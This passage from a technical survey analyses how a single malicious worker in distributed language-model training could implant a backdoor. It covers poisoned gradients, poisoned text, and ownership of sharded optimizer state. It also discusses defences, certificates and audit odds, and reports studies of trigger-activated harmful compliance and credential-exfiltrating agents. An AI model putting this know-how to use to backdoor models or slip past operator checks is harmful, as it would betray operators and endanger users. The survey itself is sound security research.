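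Karimireddy and colleagues propose two changes. The first is worker momentum, where each worker sends a running mean of its own gradients instead of the latest one. Averaging over about k steps reduces the variance of an honest worker's message by a factor of k but leaves a constant push unchanged. To stay hidden, the attacker has to shrink its push by a factor of √k, so the drift takes about Nk/z² steps to match the noise. With k = 100 and N = 1,000, a push of one standard deviation of the averaged messages takes 100,000 steps, compared with 1,000 without momentum.

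Averaging over time helps the defender sooner than the attacker. When one worker's own gradients are averaged over T steps, a constant shift of z standard deviations is z√T times the noise, and it isn't divided by the number of workers, N. On a given weight, a shift of 1σ would be about three times the noise after ten steps, long before it visibly affected the weight.

The second change is centred clipping. The server starts from the previous step's result, v, and limits how far each worker's message $m_i$ can pull it away:

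$$v \leftarrow v + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(m_i - v)\,\min\!\Big(1, \frac{\tau}{\|m_i - v\|}\Big)$$

No worker can then move the result by more than τ/N. The cost grows in proportion to N, where Krum's grows with N².

With both changes, the average squared length of the clean gradient over T steps is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\Big(\frac{1}{N}+\delta\Big)}$$

so training converges despite the attack. Without attackers, the bound improves as more workers join. The δ term doesn't, and at N = 1,000 with 10% malicious workers the bound is ten times as large as without any. For one malicious worker, δ = 1/N, and the bound grows by a factor of only √2. That comparison leaves out the constants. With the constant that Karimireddy and colleagues prove for centred clipping, 4,000, the factor for a lone worker is about 63. They say that they made no attempt to find the best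 constant, so the true cost is probably much lower.

In their tests, an image classifier trained on 25 workers, with five running "A Little Is Enough" or eleven running inner-product manipulation. Worker momentum improved nearly all the aggregation rules, and centred clipping came close to the accuracy of training without an attack. Later papers found weaknesses in both parts of the defence. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) redesigned the two attacks to get around centred clipping. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) showed that worker momentum can fail when different workers are malicious at different times. The single compromised worker considered here can't exploit this unless restarts keep moving it to new positions in the cluster and the operator loses track of its history.

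Robust rules can also discard rare data from honest participants. Karimireddy and colleagues trained digit classifiers, with no attackers present, on a dataset in which half the images showed one digit, a quarter another, and so on. Classifiers trained with the median, the geometric median or Krum learned only the two most common digits. When Wang and colleagues gave correctly labelled airline photographs to ten honest participants, Krum never selected any of those participants. Operators of language models would have good reason to worry about this, because much of what these models should learn appears in only a small share of the text.

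### What a convergence guarantee leaves open

The bound above limits the gradient of the clean loss, and a backdoor needn't affect that gradient much. At the balance point in the curvature example, the clean gradient along the pushed direction equals zσ/N. This value doesn't depend on the curvature, so we can't use it to tell how far the weight has moved. In the two-input model, training would have converged perfectly whether w₂ was 0 or 1,000.

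Clean loss also fails to show how far a rare feature's weight has moved. The displaced weight raises the clean loss by hx²/2, or z²σ²/(2N²h). Since σ² and h are both proportional to q, this increase is the same for every q, even though the displacement grows as the feature becomes rarer. Many sets of weights can therefore have nearly the same clean loss but respond differently to a trigger. Karimireddy and colleagues describe backdoors as "orthogonal to the training attacks discussed here" and as an open challenge.

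### Certificates

A certificate is a proof that a particular prediction would have been the same without the attack. It avoids the problem with clean loss because it concerns what the model does on a given input. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *CRFL*, were the first to offer a general one against backdoors in federated learning. After each round, their server limits the length of the whole weight vector and adds random noise to every weight. At the end it makes 1,000 noisy copies of the model, which vote on each prediction. The certificate gives a radius for each test input: the prediction holds as long as the attacker changed the training examples by less than that. For a single attacker who strikes in one round,

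$$\text{radius} \propto \frac{N s}{\gamma K \eta r}$$

where s is the noise per weight in that round, γ is the factor by which the attacker multiplies its update, K is the number of local training steps, and r is the poisoned share of each batch. The radius grows in proportion to N, so dilution does provide provable protection here, unless the attacker cancels it with model replacement.

The proof covers an attack in a single round and assumes a convex loss, which neural networks don't have. The experiments use models with a single linear layer on handwritten characters and loan data. Xie, Chen and colleagues sketch an extension to repeated attacks, but a worker that pushes at every step leaves no clean rounds between attacks.

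Those clean rounds matter because each one shrinks the bound on the difference between the attacked and unattacked models by a factor of 2Φ(B/s) − 1, where B is the limit on the weight vector's length and s is the standard deviation of the noise. At B/s = 3, a thousand rounds reduce the bound to 7% of its starting value. A large model would need too much noise to reach that ratio. A billion weights of typical size 0.02 form a vector of length about 630, so s would have to be about 210, or 10,000 times the size of a typical weight. Even on small models, *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) found that CRFL stopped a stronger attack only with enough noise to destroy much of the model's accuracy. *A Whole-Process Certifiably Robust Aggregation Method Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) reports much larger certified radii than CRFL, in tests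 with 10 and 20 participants.

Other methods limit how many models an attacker can reach. Xie, Chen and colleagues mention Ensemble FL, which certifies predictions against malicious participants but has to train hundreds of federated models. In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, Rose and Oprea (2026) train 10,000 models for handwritten digits and 1,000 for small photographs, each on a random sample of the data with added noise. The models then vote, and most samples contain few poisoned examples. When the models only had to tell ones from sevens, the method certified over 45% of test images as correctly classified with 2% of the training data poisoned. An older method that added noise without sampling certified none beyond 0.5%. The attacker in this setting can change only a limited number of examples by a limited amount.

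Differential privacy comes closer to what a certificate for a worker would need, because it limits how much any one contribution can change the distribution of trained models, whatever its direction. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) uses a training method that clips each example's gradient and adds noise at every step. Its certificate covers a limited number of added or removed examples together with a small change to the test input. These experiments also use digits and small photographs, and certification requires training many models.

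The same idea could in principle apply to whole workers, but the noise would have to keep pace with the accumulated push. If the operator clips each worker's gradient to length C, one worker can push up to TC/N in a single direction over T steps. Added noise of size s per weight grows only to s√T in that direction, so to match the push it needs

$$s \ge \frac{C\sqrt{T}}{N}$$

With C = 16, N = 1,000 and T = 464,000, s is about 11 for every weight at every step. The honest average in the earlier worked example had a norm of 0.5 over all the weights together, so the model would learn nothing.

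Two further certificates extend the theory towards modern training. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) bounds the weights that any model trained with methods such as Adam could reach under poisoning, even if the attacker adapts during training. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) claims to provide the first framework for certifying generated text. Earlier methods could certify only that a classification would stay the same, whereas this one also aims to rule out particular harmful changes in what a model writes. Both certificates assume a limit on how many training examples an attacker can alter, so neither bounds what one worker could do by sending arbitrary gradients throughout a run.

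## Poisoned examples as the content of one worker's gradient

Certificates for data poisoning assume an attacker who alters a limited number of training examples. A malicious worker can do the same by replacing some of its text with doctored text, computing the gradient correctly and sending the result. It doesn't need to inflate the gradient or estimate other workers' noise. The attack's success depends on how much poisoned text is needed, and experiments on language models have found that the amount can be very small.

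### A worker can do whatever a data poisoner can

Under plain averaging, with b sequences per worker, the averaged gradient is

$$\bar g = \frac{1}{Nb}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{b}\nabla\ell(w; x_{ij})$$

The right-hand side is the gradient of one batch of Nb sequences, and it doesn't depend on which worker held which sequence. A worker that fills its entire share with poisoned text therefore produces the same gradient, and the same update after clipping and the optimizer step, as someone who poisons 1/N of the training data. The survey *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) calls this reduction trivial, since anyone who can send arbitrary updates can also train on poisoned data and send the resulting update.

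Dilution by 1/N doesn't hinder poisoned examples more than any others, because training dilutes every document. In A.X K1's larger batch, each sequence supplied 1/18,432 of the gradient, and the model still learned from such sequences.

Whether arbitrary gradients give an attacker more power than poisoned data is harder to answer. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, proved that they don't in one setting, personalized federated learning. There, each user n trains a model θ_n on its own data D_n, and a penalty ties all these models to a shared model ρ:

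$$\sum_{n}\mathcal{L}_n(\theta_n, D_n) + \lambda\sum_{n}\|\rho-\theta_n\|^2$$

Suppose a malicious user sends gradients that converge and bring ρ to some target. The proof first shows that the user could have brought ρ close to that target by reporting one fixed personal model at every step. The next step is to construct a dataset labeled by that personal model. With enough of this data, training recovers the personal model arbitrarily closely, and ρ ends up near the target.

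The theorem requires convex losses, a constant learning rate and a guarantee that enough honest data recovers a user's preferred model. Deep networks generally fail the last condition. Swapping two neurons changes the weights but not the function the network computes, so no single set of weights is correct. The theorem applies to a deep network only if every layer except the last is frozen.

The attack can also require extreme values or a large number of poisoned examples. In linear regression, one example is enough, but the size of its input grows in proportion to N and its label in proportion to N², so a simple outlier check could catch it. With examples of ordinary size, the attacker needs on the order of N², or about a million for N = 1,000. These requirements are for moving the whole shared model to an arbitrary target, and a backdoor requires a much smaller change.

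Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, tried converting malicious gradients into poisoned images on deep networks. At every training step, their attacker computes a malicious gradient and then searches for images whose gradients are close to it. The attacker knows the current weights, as a data-parallel worker does. The goal was to ruin an image classifier, so the experiments include no backdoor trigger.

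An attacker who sent gradients directly and controlled 1% of the contributions reduced a small network to about 10% accuracy on ten classes, which is no better than guessing. This held for both plain gradient descent and Adam. Poisoned images were a weaker attack. With plain gradient descent, 1% poison modelled on "A Little Is Enough" made three of four runs diverge. With Adam, the same poison only lowered the best validation accuracy from 67.1% to 66.3%, and even 20% poison left accuracy between 61% and 63%.

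One reason for the gap is that an image in this dataset has only 3,072 adjustable values, far fewer than the network has weights, so most gradients don't correspond to any image. Text is similarly restricted because it consists of a limited number of discrete tokens. The experiments with poisoned text therefore give a lower bound on what a malicious worker can do.

### 250 documents at every model size

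Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested attacks with a fixed number of poisoned documents, whereas earlier studies of poisoned pretraining assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights, each on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for using computation efficiently. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double that amount of text, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. For each of these eight combinations of model and dataset size, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions and trained with three random seeds, producing 72 models in total.

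Each poisoned document consisted of up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish made of 400 to 900 tokens chosen at random from the vocabulary. The model was meant to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Souly and colleagues tested this by comparing the perplexity of the models' output with and without the trigger on 300 test prompts. They used this measure instead of an attack success rate, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success.

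With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, but the attack failed with 100. The 13-billion-weight model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, so the same 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its tokens, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest. The backdoor appeared at a similar stage of training in all the models, after a similar number of poisoned documents.

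One likely reason extra clean text made so little difference is that it never contains the trigger, so it hardly constrains the model's response to the trigger. More clean data then mainly adds steps between poisoned documents. Those steps can still slowly weaken a backdoor, as Souly and colleagues found when they continued clean training in another experiment.

### What changes the number

To run tests with less compute, Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia 6.9B, an open model with published checkpoints, from about halfway through. The new backdoor made the model switch from English to German after a trigger. This is a more specific change than producing gibberish because the model must still write sensible text. The attack success rate is the share of triggered outputs that switch language.

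They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5% over 300 steps, and success again followed the number of poisoned sequences the model had seen. Each batch contained 1,024 sequences, so a rate of 0.1% is about one poisoned sequence per step. If 1,024 workers each processed one sequence per step, a single malicious worker would supply the same amount.

In another set of runs, poisoned sequences made up 10%, 25% or 50% of each poisoned batch, and these batches came at every step, every second step or every fifth step. For a given density, the spacing made little difference to how many poisoned sequences the model needed to learn the behaviour. Denser batches required more poisoned sequences in total, but slightly fewer steps. Souly and colleagues tentatively suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data to learn the behaviour. If so, adding ten poisoned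 sequences to one step would teach the model less than adding one to each of ten steps.

A lone worker largely avoids this inefficiency because its poison can only arrive in small amounts over many steps. Even if it poisons every example it processes, poisoned examples can't make up more than 1/N of the global batch, which is 0.1% for 1,000 workers.

Souly and colleagues also tested the highest possible density, training three Pythia checkpoints on batches made up entirely of poisoned sequences. The checkpoints came from about 24%, 50% and 99% of the way through the original run, and all three used the same learning rate. Each reached a high success rate after four batches, or 4,096 poisoned sequences, so the amount of earlier clean training made no clear difference.

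The Pythia backdoor would have been hard to spot in ordinary tests. After five fully poisoned batches and 995 clean ones, the model scored within one percentage point of the original on eight standard benchmarks.

Fine-tuning gave similar results. In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples it needed. Souly and colleagues fitted this curve to the results:

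$$\text{ASR} = 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

Here n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples. On the curve, 80% success takes about 30 poisoned examples at n = 1,000 and 34 at n = 100,000 (calculated here). The paper warns that small changes to the data could produce a different equation, so the slow growth with n matters more than the exact numbers. In a separate test of the language switch on GPT-3.5-turbo, the success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for all three dataset sizes.

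The learning rate mattered much more than the amount of clean data. For GPT-3.5-turbo, lowering it by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90. The learning rate also partly explains why timing matters. When Llama's learning rate fell steadily during fine-tuning, poisoned examples concentrated at the end had little effect. With a constant rate, they worked well if there were at least 100 of them.

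### One worker's share of the tokens

Poisoned documents in the 13-billion-weight run averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. (The recipe implies shorter documents, but the model's own tokenizer probably splits random text into more tokens.) If 1,000 workers had divided the run equally, each would have processed 260 million tokens, and the 250 documents would be about 0.16% of one worker's share.

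In general, if the poison contains P tokens and the run contains D, a lone worker has to devote this fraction of its share to poison:

$$f = \frac{PN}{D}$$

The fraction reaches 100% when N = D/P, or about 620,000 workers for this run. That is around 50 times the number in the two-trillion-parameter speed test.

The next table applies the formula to the 13-billion-weight run, including a hypothetical case in which a harder behaviour needs 100 times as many documents. All of its figures are calculated.

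| Workers (N) | One worker's share of the tokens | Fraction of that share for 250 documents | Fraction for 25,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 2.0 billion | 0.02% | 2.1% |
| 1,000 | 260 million | 0.16% | 16% |
| 2,048 | 127 million | 0.33% | 33% |
| 12,288 | 21 million | 2.0% | Not possible (198%) |

The worker would need to poison only a small fraction of its steps. If each of 1,000 workers processes one sequence of 4,000 tokens per step, the run takes 65,000 steps, and one worker can deliver the 250 documents by poisoning about one step in 260. By poisoning its entire share, it could deliver about 155,000 documents, or 620 times as many.

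The drift formula shows how these numbers can be consistent with the earlier calculations, where one worker's push at a single step almost disappeared in the noise. If 250 of the 65,000 steps contain a push of one standard deviation, the total push on a single weight is about 3% of the noise accumulated over the run. But if the pushes agree across 10,000 effective coordinates, their total is about three times the noise along that direction. This calculation ignores curvature and assumes that every poisoned document pushes in the same direction, so it only shows that the results are compatible.

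If the required number of poisoned documents stays constant, a longer run makes the attack easier. With 10 trillion tokens and 1,000 workers, 420,000 poisoned tokens would be 0.004% of one worker's share. But a run that long would probably also use larger batches, and the experiments give less guidance on those.

### From a poisoned dataset to a poisoned worker

Souly and colleagues scattered poisoned documents through a dataset, so any machine could draw them. None of the language-model experiments in this section, including theirs, tested a single malicious data-parallel worker among many. The averaging formula shows that the two attacks have the same effect on one update, but not that the counts of poisoned documents carry over to a larger run with different settings.

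Batch size is the main uncertainty. A document's weight in an update is inversely proportional to batch size, and the Pythia tests always used batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 2 million tokens. Llama 3's largest batches contained 16 million, so a document of the same length would have had an eighth of the weight. Adam would partly compensate, because the noise in the average also shrinks as batches grow. If the learning rate stayed the same and noise determined the size of Adam's divisor, each document would move the weights about 2.8 times less (√8, calculated here). A lower learning rate would reduce the effect further. These corrections narrow the attacker's margin but don't remove it, because even ten times as many documents would take up only 1.6% of one worker's share at N = 1,000.

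Poisoned text may also stand out more when one small worker processes it. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) describes poisoning attacks by how much poisoned gradients differ from clean ones in length and direction. According to the paper, attacks that aim to ruin a model should produce gradients that are longer than clean ones and point the opposite way. A backdoor doesn't need to oppose the clean gradient, but gibberish is hard to predict, so it gives a high loss.

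How much a gibberish document raises a worker's average loss depends on how much other text the worker processes. Even a perfect model can't predict tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 200,000, and each one adds about 12 nats (the usual unit of loss) to the total. Suppose ordinary text has a loss of 2.5 nats per token. Replacing some of it with one gibberish document of the same length would raise the worker's average loss by about 0.5 nats if it processes a single sequence of 8,192 tokens, but by only 0.03 if it processes 16, as in the main Llama 3 layout (calculated here). An operator who logs each worker's loss might notice the larger jump, though unusual honest documents also cause jumps and a malicious worker could report a false loss. A switch into fluent German would be much less conspicuous than gibberish.

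The more important difference between the two attacks is that recomputing the gradient on a second machine can reveal that a worker secretly replaced its text. The assigned text will give a different gradient, however natural the replacement looks. If the dataset itself is poisoned, the second machine will read the same poisoned document and get the same gradient. If an operator recomputes this worker's gradient at a random 0.25% of steps, the chance of catching at least one of 250 poisoned steps is about 47% (calculated here). If a harder backdoor requires 25,000 poisoned steps, the worker is almost certain to be caught. The hardware replays at ByteDance and Google are not random audits of this kind. An aggregation rule that keeps a history of each worker's gradients could also trace repeated poison to a single worker, but ordinary training systems don't keep this history.

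### Harder behaviours

Producing gibberish is an easy lesson. Later experiments suggest that the number of poisoned examples depends heavily on what the model has to learn.

A one-word answer is among the easier backdoors to implant. Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, fine-tuned models to reply "Sure" to harmful requests that ended in a trigger word. With more than about 50 poisoned examples, the models gave this reply to nearly all triggered requests. The threshold hardly changed between datasets of 1,000 and 10,000 examples or between models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights. Some of the models went on to answer the harmful request, although the training data contained no harmful answers.

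Tool use took more examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-weight model that works as a software agent. They trained it to carry out the user's request but, once the date reached a chosen year, to also issue a command that uploaded the user's credentials. They did 161 runs with different numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and counted a run as successful if the backdoor worked on at least 90% of triggered requests. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up 49% of the data. Success became common from about 1,000.

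The threshold was not sharp. With one combination of poisoned and clean examples, four runs that differed only in their random seed had success rates from 23% to 99.7%, although their final training losses were almost the same. An attacker who sent barely enough poison would therefore not know whether the backdoor would work, and couldn't tell from the training loss whether it had.

The clean examples helped to keep the backdoor hidden. Of the 36 successful models trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 gave the malicious command on no more than 2% of untriggered requests, compared with seven of the 27 trained on more poisoned examples than clean ones. One worker among 1,000 would supply only a small minority of the examples, so the honest workers' data may help keep a backdoor specific to its trigger. The comparison is loose, because Pallakonda and colleagues used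 clean examples that closely matched the poisoned ones, and most pretraining text would not.

Difficulty can't fully explain the difference between 50 and 1,000 examples, because the two studies also used different models and training settings. In one of the tests by Souly and colleagues, changing only the learning rate changed the number of examples needed by a factor of 4.5. Both studies also used fine-tuning, so their counts don't translate directly to pretraining.

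*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest pretraining evidence on a harder behaviour, running a malicious command when a trigger appears. With 250 poisoned documents, the finished agents never ran the command at any of the three model sizes tested. With 50,000 documents and a rare string as the trigger, they issued it at least once in 32 attempts on 0.6% of prompts for the 0.6-billion-weight model, 20.8% for the 1.7-billion-weight model and 0.8% for the 4-billion-weight model. These are single runs, so the lack of a steady trend with size may be chance. Hu and colleagues report a result from before post-training for only one run, the 4-billion-weight model with 50,000 documents. It issued the command on 0.0% of prompts, but this is weak evidence that it hadn't learned the behaviour, because it had not yet learned the chat format used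 in the test. The results therefore don't show whether the models never learned the behaviour or learned it and then lost it. The 50,000 documents made up 0.01% to 0.07% of the training tokens, or 10% to 70% of the share of one worker in 1,000.

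## Parts of the update that one worker controls without dilution

With N workers, each worker's own gradient has a weight of 1/N in the average. In most large runs, a worker also adds up gradients on behalf of the others and calculates new values for part of the model. A false value from either job reaches every other worker at full strength.

### Adding up gradients for the others

*ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) explains that an all-reduce usually has two steps. In reduce-scatter, the workers divide the gradient into one block per worker, and each worker ends up with the total for its block. In all-gather, each worker sends its finished block to all the others. With four workers, worker 3 might produce the gradient total for the third quarter of the weights. In a ring, partial totals travel from neighbour to neighbour, and each worker adds its own values before passing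 them on.

If worker 3 sends out a false total, all four copies of the model receive it. The copies still match, so comparing them doesn't reveal that the total was false.

Under plain averaging with no limits, the ability to falsify a total adds little, because one worker can already produce any average by sending an oversized gradient. A limit on each worker's gradient doesn't prevent a worker from falsifying a total, since its own gradient can be normal. That worker also has the honest total for its block before it replies, which a worker that only sends a gradient does not.

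But the false total affects only 1/N of the weights. If every worker runs the optimizer itself, gradient clipping and Adam still apply to the false total. A steady push on one of those weights could then move it by up to about one learning rate per step, compared with the 3.2% of a learning rate found earlier for shifting one gradient among 1,000 by one standard deviation.

*DMuon-2* (Liu, Chengze and colleagues, 2026) describes servers in which the switch connecting the GPUs can add up values itself, so the adding doesn't always happen on another worker's chip. When the switch does the adding, the operator has to trust it for that part of the sum.

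### One owner for each slice of the weights

Sharding the optimizer's memory goes a step further. Rajbhandari and colleagues report that Adam needs 16 bytes per weight in the usual setup with 16-bit and 32-bit numbers. The weight and its gradient together take four bytes, and the other 12 hold a more precise copy of the weight and Adam's two running means. A model with 7.5 billion weights therefore needs 120 gigabytes, and ordinary data parallelism stores all of it on every worker.

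ZeRO, introduced by Rajbhandari and colleagues, removes the duplication in three stages. In the first, each worker keeps the optimizer state for only 1/N of the weights, updates those weights and sends the new values to all the others. The second stage also divides the gradients among the workers, and the third also divides the weights. With 64 workers, the 120 gigabytes per worker shrink to 31.4 in the first stage, 16.6 in the second and 1.9 in the third. The first two stages need no more network traffic than ordinary data parallelism, and the third needs 50% more. Fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP) in PyTorch, a widely used software library, works the same way.

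*ZeRO-Offload* (2021) describes the portions that the GPUs update as mutually exclusive, so each weight has one owner. The other workers can't recompute the new weights to check them because they don't have the owner's running means or, from the second stage on, the summed gradient. Adam runs on the owner, so it doesn't limit what a malicious owner can send.

| What the worker supplies | Weights affected | Division by N | Steps that honest workers still carry out |
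|---|---|---|---|
| Its own gradient | All | Yes | Clipping and optimizer |
| The total for one block, with a full optimizer on every worker | 1/N | No | Clipping and optimizer |
| New weights for its slice, with sharded optimizer state | 1/N | No | None |

In the first row, the last column assumes that the other owners are honest.

Meta used FSDP to shard the optimizer state and gradients of Llama 3 405B. If the main layout split them evenly over its 128 workers, each worker owned about 3.2 billion weights, each of the worker's 16 servers about 198 million, and each GPU about 25 million (all calculated here). *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* also reports that checkpointing saved each GPU's model state. In a system like this, if a worker falsified its slice, later checkpoints would include the false values, and rolling back to one of those checkpoints would restore them.

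Small models often don't need sharding. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a report on a family of Portuguese language models, describes keeping a full copy of the model on every GPU for the models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights and sharding with FSDP for the one with 3.7 billion. *TorchTitan* (2024) describes PyTorch's own pretraining software, which shards over all available GPUs by default. With that default, each worker's slice shrinks as the cluster grows, but the worker still controls its slice completely.

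A hybrid version, HSDP, limits the exposure. It shards the model within a group of GPUs, usually one server, and each group holds a complete copy. Every group applies the same update from the same summed gradient. If one GPU wrote false weights, only its own group would use them directly. They would affect the other groups only through that group's gradients, which averaging dilutes. An operator could detect that the copies no longer matched, but the false weights would still get into the final model if the operator saved it from that group.

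Plain HSDP repeats Muon's whole-matrix calculation in every group. DMuon-2, a system by Liu and colleagues, removes this duplication by giving each matrix one owner GPU in the entire cluster. No other GPU holds that matrix's summed gradient or optimizer state, so the slice an attacker controls becomes a few complete matrices. Liu and colleagues tested the system on up to 256 GPUs and report that it was used in pretraining two production models.

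### Whether part of a model is enough

A slice is useful for a backdoor only if changing its weights alone can produce the behaviour. The closest experiment used pipeline parallelism, where each participant holds a few complete layers. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, a study led by the decentralised training company Gensyn, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) call their attack the first backdoor attack on pipeline parallelism.

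The model was Llama-3.2 1B Instruct, divided into four stages of four layers each. The attacker controlled the second stage and could not see the model's input or output text. Before the run, the attacker trained only the second stage of a copy of the base model to answer harmful requests that ended in a trigger word. While the participants fine-tuned the real model on conversations about finance, the attacker added the difference between the trained stage and the original to its own stage in small portions.

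Ersoy and colleagues used a separate model to label responses as safe or unsafe. The fine-tuned model responded safely to about 80% of harmful requests without the trigger, but to only 6% with it. Fine-tuning without an attack also left about 20% of responses unsafe, so the attack hardly changed behaviour when the trigger was absent. The loss on finance text stayed close to that of a clean run. The backdoor partly survived later safety training.

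*Backdoor in the Middle*, Gensyn's summary of the study, concludes that controlling a single stage is enough to attack pipeline parallelism. The experiment supports this for a stage that holds a quarter of the layers in a small model. The experiment lasted 750 fine-tuning steps, and the attacker knew the base model and which layers it would hold. In pretraining, the rest of the model would keep changing for hundreds of thousands of steps, so a change prepared for one set of weights might stop working.

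A sharded slice also differs in size and shape from the stage that Ersoy and colleagues tested. Their stage contained roughly 250 million weights. A worker in the main Llama 3 layout owned over ten times as many, but they made up less than 1% of the model. The current version of FSDP cuts each weight tensor along its first dimension, as *TorchTitan* explains, so a worker typically holds a thin band of many matrices instead of several complete layers. Ersoy and colleagues didn't test a slice like that. Under DMuon-2, a worker would hold a few complete matrices, which would be closer to their stage but still a much smaller share of a large model.

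The experiment does resemble a sharded run in that some values come from only one participant and can't be checked against another's. In *Position*, Lu, Dai and colleagues (2024) studied malicious stages that sabotage training by altering the values they pass on. They point out that with only one pipeline, no other participant produces comparable values, so the outlier filters developed for averaged gradients can't be applied directly. Adding pipelines would supply such values but take more computing power. A large data-parallel run has many copies of each stage to compare, but sharding can still leave only one owner for the optimizer state of each weight.

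### Checking the workers that add up the gradients

*Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, by Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, treats false totals as a separate kind of attack. Its protocol is meant for volunteers who train a model together without a trusted server. Each participant combines one part of the gradient for everyone, using centred clipping instead of a plain average.

Gorbunov and colleagues distinguish gradient attacks, in which participants send false gradients, from aggregation attacks, in which they return false totals for the parts they combine. If b of n participants are malicious, false gradients can shift the result by at most τb/n in any direction, where τ is the clipping limit. False totals can cause a larger change, but only in the fraction b/n of entries that the malicious participants combine.

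A participant can't check a total directly without receiving everyone's gradients, which would defeat the purpose of sharing the work. The protocol uses a random test instead. If x is the claimed average of one part, the differences between the true gradients and x must add up to zero. After the participants have committed to their results, they jointly draw a random direction r, and each publishes a single number. For a plain average, this number would be

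$$s_i = r\cdot(g_i - x), \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i = 0$$

The protocol's version also includes the clipping factor for each gradient. A false x almost always makes the sum differ from zero, because a random direction r is very unlikely to be perpendicular to the error. r must be chosen after x is fixed, since someone who knew r in advance could choose an error that the test would miss.

Malicious participants could still publish false values of $s_i$ to cover for one another. To prevent this, the protocol picks random validators at every step to recompute other participants' gradients and published numbers. The group bans anyone caught cheating or making a false accusation.

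With n participants, the checks add about n² numbers to each participant's network traffic. For 1,000 participants, that is a million numbers, or 0.1% of the size of the gradient for a model with a billion weights (calculated here). Recomputing gradients adds more overhead. In tests with 16 participants, seven of them malicious, one or two validators were enough for an image classifier to recover from every attack tried. With two validators, validation used an eighth of the computing power. The group usually banned all the attackers within 150 steps.

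Those attacks used false gradients, so the evidence that the test on totals works is mainly the mathematical proof. They also aimed to ruin the model rather than plant a backdoor. Each participant kept the whole model and ran the optimizer itself, so the protocol can detect a false total but doesn't check the new weights that the owner of a slice sends out.

### Full strength on a small share of the weights

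Suppose a malicious worker wants to change the response to a trigger, and the response depends equally on every weight. It can move all d weights by δ/N each through its diluted gradient, or move the d/N weights in its slice by δ each. For small changes, both have the same effect on the triggered loss, since the movements add up to δd/N either way. If the clean loss has the same curvature along every weight, though, the concentrated change does N times as much damage to it, because that damage grows with the square of each movement. (These are our own calculations.)

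Owning a slice is therefore not automatically a better way to implant a backdoor. Its advantage is that the ordinary update doesn't limit the size of δ. Without sharding, Adam would largely prevent one huge gradient from installing a prepared set of weights, but an owner can send those weights directly. Honest workers can't simply reverse the change at the next step, because their corrections to the slice go to the owner, who can ignore them. Only the rest of the model can adapt. The change can still damage ordinary behaviour, so a hidden backdoor would have to use changes within the slice that hardly affect how the model handles clean text.

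If a worker only sends gradients, its push is divided by N, so its success depends mainly on whether such pushes can accumulate into a backdoor. Adding workers shrinks the slice of weights that an owner updates but doesn't weaken the owner's control over that slice. The owner's success therefore depends on whether 1/N of the weights can hold the backdoor and whether anyone checks the owner's calculations.

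One possible check is to give every slice a second owner on a different worker and compare the results. For a model the size of Llama 3 405B, a second copy of the optimizer state, at 12 bytes per weight, would take up about 4.9 terabytes, or 0.3 gigabytes on each of 16,384 80-gigabyte GPUs (calculated here). The second owner would need to sum the gradients itself, because a false sum from the first would corrupt both results, and this would add network traffic at every step.

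## Whether the backdoor survives the rest of pretraining

A worker that stays malicious until the last step can keep reinforcing the backdoor. If the operator replaces it partway through, all later steps are clean, and the backdoor has to survive them without reinforcement. Which case applies depends partly on how long one machine stays in a run.

### How long a machine stays in place

The failure figures for Llama 3 allow a rough estimate of how long a server stays in a training run. Meta's 16,384 GPUs sat in 2,048 servers, and the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. If the operator replaced one server after each interruption, and every server was equally likely to fail, a given server would stay for 264 days on average and have about an 81% chance of lasting the full 54 days (calculated here, like the other tenure figures). Some interruptions probably did not require a new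 server, so the real average may be longer.

A worker in the main Llama 3 layout spans 16 servers. At the same rate, the attacker would lose one of them about every 16 days and have only a 4% chance of keeping all 16 for 54 days. On Trinity Large, each GPU is a worker, so the attacker needs to keep only one server, which would usually last the 54 days.

Some operators replace more machines than they need to. ByteDance, for example, may remove eight to get rid of one or two faulty ones. With interruptions at Meta's rate, removing eight servers each time would have made the average stay 33 days.

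These estimates apply only to an attacker who is tied to particular hardware. If the malicious code is in the software the operator installs on replacement machines, those machines will be compromised too. But an attacker with that much access could probably reach many workers, which is a different and much easier attack.

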